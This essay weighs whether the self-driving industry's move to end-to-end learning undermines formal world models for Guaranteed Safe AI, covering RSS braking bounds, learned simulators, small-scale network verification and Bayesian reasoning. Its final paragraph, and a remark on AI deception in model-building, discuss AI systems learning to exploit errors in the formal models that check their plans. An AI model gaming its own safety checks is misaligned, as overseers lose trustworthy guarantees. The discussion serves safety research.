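Little evidence has been published on this. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a learned simulator from Wayve that generates several camera views from structured inputs and from a driving network's internal representations. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve claims that in early studies, simulated testing with GAIA-3 closely matched real driving results and the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. That rate is presumably the share of generated tests that were too flawed to use.

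Simulated and real tests may give similar overall results but differ widely on individual scenes. Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 scenes in simulation and on a test track, and the driver fails ten times in each, a failure rate of 1%. The ten simulated failures could be in the same scenes as the ten real ones or in ten entirely different scenes. If the scenes are different, fixing the simulated failures would do nothing for the real ones. To show which is the case, the developer would have to publish a scene-by-scene comparison.

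Wayve seems to regard the question as open too. According to EVMagz, it is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to find out whether generative simulators such as GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluation. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that Waymo had released no benchmark results or independent evaluation for the Waymo World Model.

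*World Engine* comes closest to connecting simulation with the road. It took a driving network trained on more than 80,000 hours of recordings and trained it further on simulated dangerous scenes. The network's collision rate then fell by up to 45.5% in a separate industrial simulator with over 10,000 scenarios. A car using the network also drove 200 kilometres on real roads without the safety driver having to take over.

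The road test can't confirm the simulated improvement. With no interventions in 200 kilometres, we can be 95% confident only that the car needs an intervention less than once every 67 kilometres on average. Even the unimproved network might have managed the same drive. The 45.5% improvement was measured in simulated collisions, and how much of it carries over to real ones is unknown.

### A car that usually brakes gently

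Even if a learned simulator were shown to resemble real traffic very closely, it would still be unsuitable for a proof, because it generates examples of what might happen, while a proof has to cover everything its assumptions allow.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann explains that a proof instead needs a model that is accurate, though not necessarily exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature does stay below 50, even though the prediction doesn't distinguish 12 from 49. An over-approximation is sound if it is accurate in this sense, and the model doesn't have to assign probabilities to the possibilities it leaves open.

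For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, 40 metres apart, and the follower reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as RSS permits with the parameters used earlier. In a learned simulator, the car ahead brakes as cars did in the training videos, whereas a bounded model allows any braking up to 8 metres per second squared. The shares in the second column are invented for illustration.

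| Car ahead brakes at (m/s²) | Share of simulated encounters | Result for the follower | Allowed by the bounded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 99.99% | No collision | Yes |
| 6 | 0.009% | Hits it at 6.4 m/s | Yes |
| 8 | 0.001% | Hits it at 12.1 m/s | Yes |
| 10 | Never | Hits it at 14.4 m/s | No |

The follower crashes in one simulated encounter in 10,000. If engineers run 1,000 encounters, they have a 90% chance of seeing no crash. They would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. More runs bring the measured crash rate closer to the simulator's own rate of 0.01%, but they can't correct that rate if the simulator makes hard braking too rare. If the videos contained no braking at 10 metres per second squared, the simulator may never produce any.

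The bounded model needs only one calculation, for the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes steadily at the limit of 8. Any other braking pattern within the limit leaves that car at least as far down the road at every moment. In the worst case the follower needs 58.2 metres and has 40, so the verifier rejects the gap without running a simulation. The same calculation would have shown that a 60-metre gap was enough for every way the car ahead could brake within the limit.

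The bounded model is a poor forecast. It doesn't reflect that 99.99% of these encounters end well, and it makes the follower drop back 18 metres because of the other 0.01%. Ammann accepts this kind of trade-off. In an example from biology, she proposes ruling out any virus whose proteins might help it enter a human cell, and notes that the rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

The last row of the table is a problem for both models, since some cars can brake harder than 8 m/s². Readers can spot this error by comparing the number with the brakes on a modern car, but they can't inspect a learned model's 2 billion parameters to find out how hard its simulated cars can brake.

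In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a research fellow at the University of York, also distinguishes prediction from assurance. Zou argues that learned world models capture regularities well but usually leave out operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal relationships. For example, a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer has to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse during a drive or a sensor degrades.

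Human drivers tend to slow down in fog, so recordings of fog are mostly recordings of slow traffic. A simulator trained on them might generate slow, well-spaced cars whenever it generates fog, making fog look safer than it would be for a learned driver that kept its speed. Engineers can partly correct for this if the simulator accepts driving commands, because they can make the car go faster. But the network must then simulate fast driving in fog realistically, even though its training data contains few examples.

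The two kinds of model aren't sharply distinct. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. Its engineers couldn't easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they used an approximation with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The approximation's error has no certified limit, but Ammann suggests that a monitor could compare the real ball with the predicted one and switch to a backup controller if they diverge. The guarantees she wants can also be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. That is a stronger claim than an estimate of 1% from samples, because samples can miss a whole class of events.

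### Could enough miles replace a proof?

People wanted proofs because they wanted good reason to believe a car won't hurt anyone. If a company can provide that reason with a driving record and a large simulator, it may not need a formal world model.

Waymo has the strongest record. By December 2025, after well over 100 million miles without a human driver, it claimed more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. By August 2026 the total had passed 200 million miles, and Waymo said it was also using its automated Critic to examine tens of billions of simulated miles. The crash comparison is the company's own and depends on which human drivers and roads it chose, but a tenfold difference leaves a lot of room for error.

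A driving record also covers things a proof leaves out. Crash statistics include every crash caused by a failure of the RSS assumptions, along with those caused by oil on the road, misread lane markings and children chasing balls. They count all the accidents the cars had, whoever caused them, which is what David Manheim's critic wanted to know.

The record is weakest for rare events. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without a certain kind of crash, we can be 95% confident that such a crash happens less than once per 67 million miles. Those miles may also count for less once the company retrains the network or moves to a city with snow.

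Simulation can fill part of this gap by concentrating on the dangerous moments. The rate of a certain crash is the rate at which the dangerous scene occurs, multiplied by the probability that the driver crashes in it:

$$r_{\text{crash}} = r_{\text{scene}} \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scene})$$

Road data can show how often a dangerous situation occurs, and simulation can estimate how often the driver crashes in it. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the driver crashes in 20 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, or 0.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one crash in 50 million miles, without the developer having to drive billions of miles. The developer can also run a new version of the software through the same 10,000 cut-ins before it reaches a public road.

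However, if the simulated cars cut in a little too gently and the true probability is 1%, the real rate is one crash in 10 million miles. Simulating a million cut-ins instead of 10,000 would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The claim depends on how closely simulated failures match real ones, and developers have barely begun to publish measurements of that.

A formal model also depends on evidence, since somebody has to check that cars ahead don't brake harder than the assumed limit. That check concerns one number, and a single car braking at 10 m/s² would refute a limit of 8 m/s². Testing whether a simulator produces the right mixture of cut-ins, drivers and weather takes far more data, and no single observation would settle it. But the simulator can be tried on situations nobody has written a formal rule for, which still make up most of driving.

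Waymo says in the last of its ten lessons that nothing replaces fully autonomous miles, because driving without a human driver exposes situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". The company can gather those miles only by driving among other people, so it gets its strongest evidence about any new version after the public has begun sharing the road with it.

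## Does the end-to-end turn count as evidence against formal world models?

No public account describes a developer verifying a whole driving system against a formal world model before putting the car on the road. People wrote Tesla's 300,000 lines of code, Motional's planning rules and comma.ai's model predictive controller by hand, but none of that software came with a proof that the car would avoid collisions. End-to-end learning therefore can't have replaced such a proof, though a sceptic can still ask why none existed.

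### The proofs that exist

Researchers have proved properties of parts of a driving system, or of simplified versions of one. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes earlier formal work as relying on abstract models or runtime monitoring, or as covering only part of the software. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) mentions a demonstration in which a Cadillac SRX verified automatic lane changes while driving. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) reports running its planner and controller on a scaled-down car on two physical tracks, and leaves moving obstacles to future work.

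Ishii's own proof concerns the part of Autoware that makes the car follow a planned trajectory. The model tracks a target point as seen from the car, $x$ metres ahead and $y$ metres to the left:

$$x' = v(ky-1),\qquad y' = -vkx,\qquad v' = a$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $k$ the curvature of its path and $a$ its acceleration. If the car drives straight, $k$ is zero and the target comes closer at speed $v$. In the model, the controller can use any curvature and acceleration that meet a list of conditions, rather than following Autoware's control law. Ishii used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car within those conditions stays close to the planned positions and speeds.

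Ishii separately tested whether Autoware keeps to the conditions by recording simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and checking the recordings with a script. The car reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. The model contains no other traffic, and the controller would follow the planner's path just as accurately if it led into another vehicle.

For end-to-end driving there is even less. Formal verification of such networks "remains largely unexplored", according to Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, who tried it on four small networks that steer a simulated car at a constant 20 miles an hour. At each of many points along a road, they rendered one image in clear conditions and another in, for example, fog, and then defined every blend of the two:

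$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

Bound propagation passes the whole range of $s$ through the network's layers and computes limits that the steering can't exceed. A few equations of motion then turn those limits into a claim about whether the car stays in its lane. The simulated car has 67 centimetres to spare on either side, and a steering error of 0.84 degrees would take it across that margin in a little under two seconds.

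The method found a weakness that testing at the recorded conditions would have missed, because one network's worst case lay at an intermediate strength. But the largest of the four networks has only about 102,000 neurons, and it controls just the steering.

### Is the absence itself evidence?

Andrew Dickson, one of the two critics whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mainly answers, thinks such absences count as evidence. He argues that proofs about how machines behave in the physical world would be so valuable that, if they were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind.

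Mobileye is a good example for his argument. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduced RSS, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) asked what minimal requirements every self-driving car must satisfy and how to verify them. The company had the expertise, a commercial motive and plenty of cars, but nine years later its published proof still covers the rules and not a vehicle.

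There are more mundane explanations, though. The regulators described earlier ask for tests, audits and a safety case, so companies don't need to spend money on a proof. Companies could also put cars on the road and count the crashes. This is slow. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating an improvement on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. But companies have evidently found shorter test records good enough to launch with.

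Cars are also hard to verify for reasons that have little to do with traffic. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, note that a modern vehicle combines many kinds of hardware, each running its own software. Mitra (2025) calls formal analysis of systems that use neural networks for perception highly desirable but very challenging in practice. A developer could have a perfect model of how other cars move and still be unable to prove anything about the whole vehicle, because the networks that interpret its camera images are so hard to analyze.

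Nora Ammann, who wrote the reply to Dickson, prefers to compare AI with bridges. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the proposal, she says that in the 1870s apparently about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now calculate precisely how likely a particular bridge is to collapse under a particular load. Somebody in 1875 could have taken the lack of reliable calculations as a sign that there would never be any. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a method which doesn't exist yet never will, but it is limited because driving software has to recognise what is around it and a bridge doesn't.

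### What the sceptic can take from driving

Sceptics can argue against formal world models without an example of a proof that failed. Hand-written accounts of traffic didn't keep up as developers tried to handle more of it. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo, one of the people who built them, told Understanding AI that driving isn't a task "where you can just enumerate a set of variables" sufficient for driving well. A formal world model is such an enumeration. Wayve and Tesla go further than Waymo and, citing the bitter lesson, expect single, simple networks to win in the end.

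End-to-end training may also remove the readable distances and speeds that a proof would need. Ghalan and colleagues note that the best-performing end-to-end networks fit worst with safety standards, which assume that engineers can list the ways a component might fail.

A network replaced comma.ai's geometric simulator, and Ghalan and colleagues had a similar experience on a small scale. They first described fog with a standard optical formula, which produced images reasonably similar to the simulator's foggy ones. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula. Formulas for night failed in the same way, and their method couldn't represent the random element in the simulator's rain. They conclude that the difficulty lies in describing the disturbance mathematically, not in solving the mathematics afterwards.

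Waymo's onboard checker also uses learned techniques. If a company with that much experience needs learning even in its checker, hand-written limits may not be enough for checking, the job that defenders of formal models most want them to do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the general version of this case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a popular software-testing tool, and says he quite likes formal verification, but he objects to three hopes that people place in it. First, he argues that the weights of a neural network with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools. Second, a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Third, he argues that explicit software won't outperform machine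 learning at the things machine learning does best.

Ammann largely agrees about the weights but says the point isn't central, because the guarantees she wants concern the formal world model and not the inside of a large network. The complaint about moving the problem is stronger. RSS replaces the question "will we hit the car ahead?" with "can the car ahead brake harder than 8 metres per second squared?", which somebody still has to answer. But the new question is much easier, so the change helps.

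The part of Hatfield-Dodds's argument that driving supports is his remark about competition, which concerns how well a system does its job. He adds that people should use explicit software where it outperforms learning.

### Forecasts lost, and bounds are a different job

Dolgov was talking about the variables a *good driver* needs. Staying far enough behind the next car takes only the gap, the two speeds and a few assumed limits. The RSS formula leaves out the other driver's glance over her shoulder and compensates by requiring more distance. Learning outperformed software that had to predict traffic accurately or choose a sensible manoeuvre, whereas a model for a proof only has to cover everything that can happen.

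The simulators also seem to be weaker evidence against formal world models than they first appear. comma.ai's geometry and the fog formula both describe how the world looks to a camera. Both projects still used equations for how a car moves. Goff and colleagues kept a separate vehicle model for comma.ai's learned simulator, and Ghalan and colleagues used equations of motion to convert a steering error into a distance across the lane. Developers seem to be abandoning hand-written models of optics much faster than hand-written models of mechanics.

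Several developers kept explicit checks beside their learned drivers, and Waymo kept separate modules partly for validation. Understanding AI explains that a company must be able to show that its cars are safe, which is hard with a black box. Engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check the output of Waymo's sensor-fusion module to see whether it found them all. According to the same article, Wayve will probably add more testable components as it prepares to sell its technology, if it isn't already doing so.

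This defence works only if the bounds are tight enough to be useful. A comment under Ammann's post, evidently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind are feasible without being vacuous. In driving, that objection holds for cars alongside but not for the car ahead. Suppose RSS assumed that the car ahead could brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than most cars can. With the other parameters used earlier, the gap at 25 metres per second would grow from 58 metres to 71, which is inconvenient but still drivable. But a car in the next lane can physically swerve at any moment, and a model that allows for this forbids driving beside anyone.

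RSS avoids this problem only by assuming that other drivers behave reasonably. So some driving situations have a sound and usable bound, while in others the bound holds only if people follow the rules.

### How far should any of this move a belief?

Let $F$ be the claim that formal world models will fail, in the sense that nobody will build ones good enough to support useful safety guarantees for capable AI systems. How far an observation $E$ should change the probability of $F$ depends on how likely $E$ was if $F$ is true and how likely it was if $F$ is false:

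$$P(F\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E\mid F)\,P(F)+P(E\mid \text{not }F)\,(1-P(F))}$$

If the probability that formal models will fail starts at 0.50, an observation that had a probability of 0.9 if they will fail and 0.8 if they won't raises it to $0.45/(0.45+0.40)$, or 0.53. An observation with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 raises it to $0.25/(0.25+0.05)$, or 0.83. The second observation was less likely in both cases, but it changes the belief much more because only the ratio between the two probabilities matters.

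Every probability in the table below is invented, to show how the reasoning works.

| Observation | Probability if formal models will fail | Probability if they won't | Belief moves from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planners replace hand-written ones | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| A learned simulator replaces a hand-built one | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| No deployed car has a proof for the whole system | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
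| Developers keep explicit checks | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| A serious attempt at such a proof fails because nobody can bound traffic usefully (no public example) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |

The top row is the end-to-end turn as people usually describe it. It barely changes the belief that formal models will succeed, because someone who holds that belief also expects networks to get better at choosing manoeuvres. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues even assumes that the AI under test may be a network nobody can interpret.

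For that row, five developers provide little more evidence than one, because Tesla, Waymo, Wayve, Motional and openpilot all responded to the same improvement in neural networks and read each other's announcements. Five independent observations with a ratio of 0.9 to 0.8 would raise the belief from 0.50 to 0.64.

People will disagree most about the missing proof. Someone who thinks a workable method would have reached the road by now might replace the 0.6 with 0.3, which would raise the belief to 0.76. Someone who thinks companies had no reason to bother would use 0.9, which would bring the belief to 0.51. Neither estimate has much to do with end-to-end learning, because cars also lacked such proofs when people wrote the planners by hand.

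The bottom row would be strong evidence. It would require a developer that had good perception, money and a real incentive to finish the proof, but found every honest limit on other road users' behavior either false or too strict to drive with. The sideways problem in RSS suggests how this could happen. As far as the public record shows, no developer has attempted the proof under those conditions.

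### Who would write the models?

The objection also depends on the assumption that people must write formal world models by hand, as they mostly did for the ones that exist in driving. Ammann concedes that the systems whose formally verified properties people rely on today are simpler than the ones she has in mind and take a great deal of labour to build.

She answers that AI can do much of the modelling. She imagines an assistant that suggests parts of a model, proposes edits and produces counterexamples that show a human expert what the model leaves out. Other systems might search the scientific literature for hypotheses. She doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could then end up in the model that is supposed to keep AI safe. She wants people to still be able to audit the result.

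Ammann also disputes the usual reading of the bitter lesson. She takes it as an argument against hard-coded heuristics and for anything that improves with more computation, such as learning and search, both of which an AI uses when it helps to write and check formal models. That seems right about the search for a proof, but it's less convincing about the finished model, which would still contain the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against. Relying on more computation also makes the auditing she wants harder, because the amount of model that computers can generate grows faster than the number of experts who can read it.

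Learning can also help build the model itself. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that formal verification has usually assumed an accurate mathematical model of the system, and calls data-driven approaches essential where the dynamics are unknown. A sceptic can take this as admitting that hand-written models are not always adequate. A defender can reply that the field kept the formal guarantee and changed the source of the model. Either way, the survey weakens the objection, which assumes that formal world models are hand-engineered.

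Automated proof has improved. Ammann cites a rise in scores from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate for automatic program verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write both a program and its proof, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Kleppmann (2025) expects in *Prediction* that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

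All of those results are about software and mathematics. Dickson accepts that AI will help prove theorems, but says many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people write the model and the specification. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software was free of certain bugs, but no guarantee about the landing.

Driving suggests that both of them are partly right. AI could plausibly do much of the work that Hasuo expects a comprehensive set of RSS rules to require, by drafting the rule for each situation and looking for cases where it fails. But a theorem prover cannot determine how hard the car ahead brakes, whether the grey patch on the road is ice, or how far the pedestrian is from the bumper, because these have to be measured.

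Measurement may be improving as well. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mitra describes proving that a system is safe if its perception network's uncertainty stays within certain bounds, then giving a statistical guarantee of whether the network meets them. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing such guarantees in 2024 by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Although the deck moves, it is a single known object, so the task is very different from perceiving a street full of scooters.

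Ammann would catch the remaining errors with a runtime monitor and a cautious backup. The comment that appears to be by Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anybody who really had a guarantee. That objection takes "guarantee" to mean a promise about the world. Ishii's proof is a guarantee in a more modest sense. It holds if the controller meets certain conditions, and the monitoring checks whether it did.

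The same commenter called the whole programme "vaporware". Another found that unfair, since the paper that set it out was less than a year old. The paper is now more than two years old, so that defence no longer applies. The public results for driving are a controller that follows paths in simulation and some small steering networks.

### From roads to power grids, laboratories and chatbots

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, jokingly calls self-driving a "notoriously easy domain" for a formal world model. The relevant physics is centuries old, and legislatures have already written down much of what counts as acceptable driving. If formal guarantees can't be achieved even for driving, the argument goes, they must be hopeless in biology.

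Ammann thinks that formal models suit fields with a solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics, and that they suit problems badly when the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out. Driving only partly meets these criteria. Its mechanics are well understood, but a crash can depend on what one driver does in the next second, which an average over many drivers can't predict.

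An electricity grid, one of the applications she favours, looks better in this respect. Its operators know what is connected to it and meter the important parts, so a controller doesn't have to identify equipment from images. The total demand from millions of customers is also fairly predictable. Perception is the greatest obstacle to a proof in driving, and a failure caused by perception is little evidence about a system that reads its inputs from instruments.

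A car travelling at 30 metres per second also can't simply do nothing, as a DNA synthesis machine can when a requested sequence isn't on an approved list. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe, which Hatfield-Dodds said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that they had meant something much simpler: a safety board lists the permitted sequences, and the machine makes only those. This check needs almost no model of biology, although the board still needs one to draw up the list.

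Cars can fall back on braking. With the RSS parameters used earlier, a car travelling at 25 metres per second can stop within 7 seconds, so a guarantee only has to cover a few seconds at a time. Dickson expects formal guarantees to hold only over short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees are enough if a system can always return to a safe state. That suits a car, which can usually stop, but not a laboratory that has already released a pathogen.

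In medicine it isn't even clear what the equations would be. Asked about an AI doctor, Ammann told Labenz that a model lacking knowledge can always treat everything as possibly toxic and forbid it, which would be safe but useless. RSS avoids this because people have settled, through a century of traffic law, what drivers may assume about one another, but there are no comparable agreed assumptions about what a cell will do.

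For chatbots, Ammann doesn't recommend the approach, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. A commenter asked how anybody could write a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by any message shorter than $N$ bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for $N$. This assumption has the same form as the limit on braking in RSS, but engineers can measure braking on a test track, and it's hard to think of an acceptable experiment for measuring $N$.

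Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the proposal with Ammann and others, told Labenz that the leading self-driving companies probably already use versions of it. The public evidence supports only the weaker claim that some of them check planned trajectories against explicit limits. An AI system that has to get its plans past a formal model could learn to exploit the model's errors, and a more capable system would be better at it. Even a complete proof for a car would not address this problem, which matters more outside driving because other drivers rarely search for situations in which RSS's assumptions fail. Networks at comma.ai learned to exploit the distortions in their hand-built simulator in a similar way, though nobody intended this.
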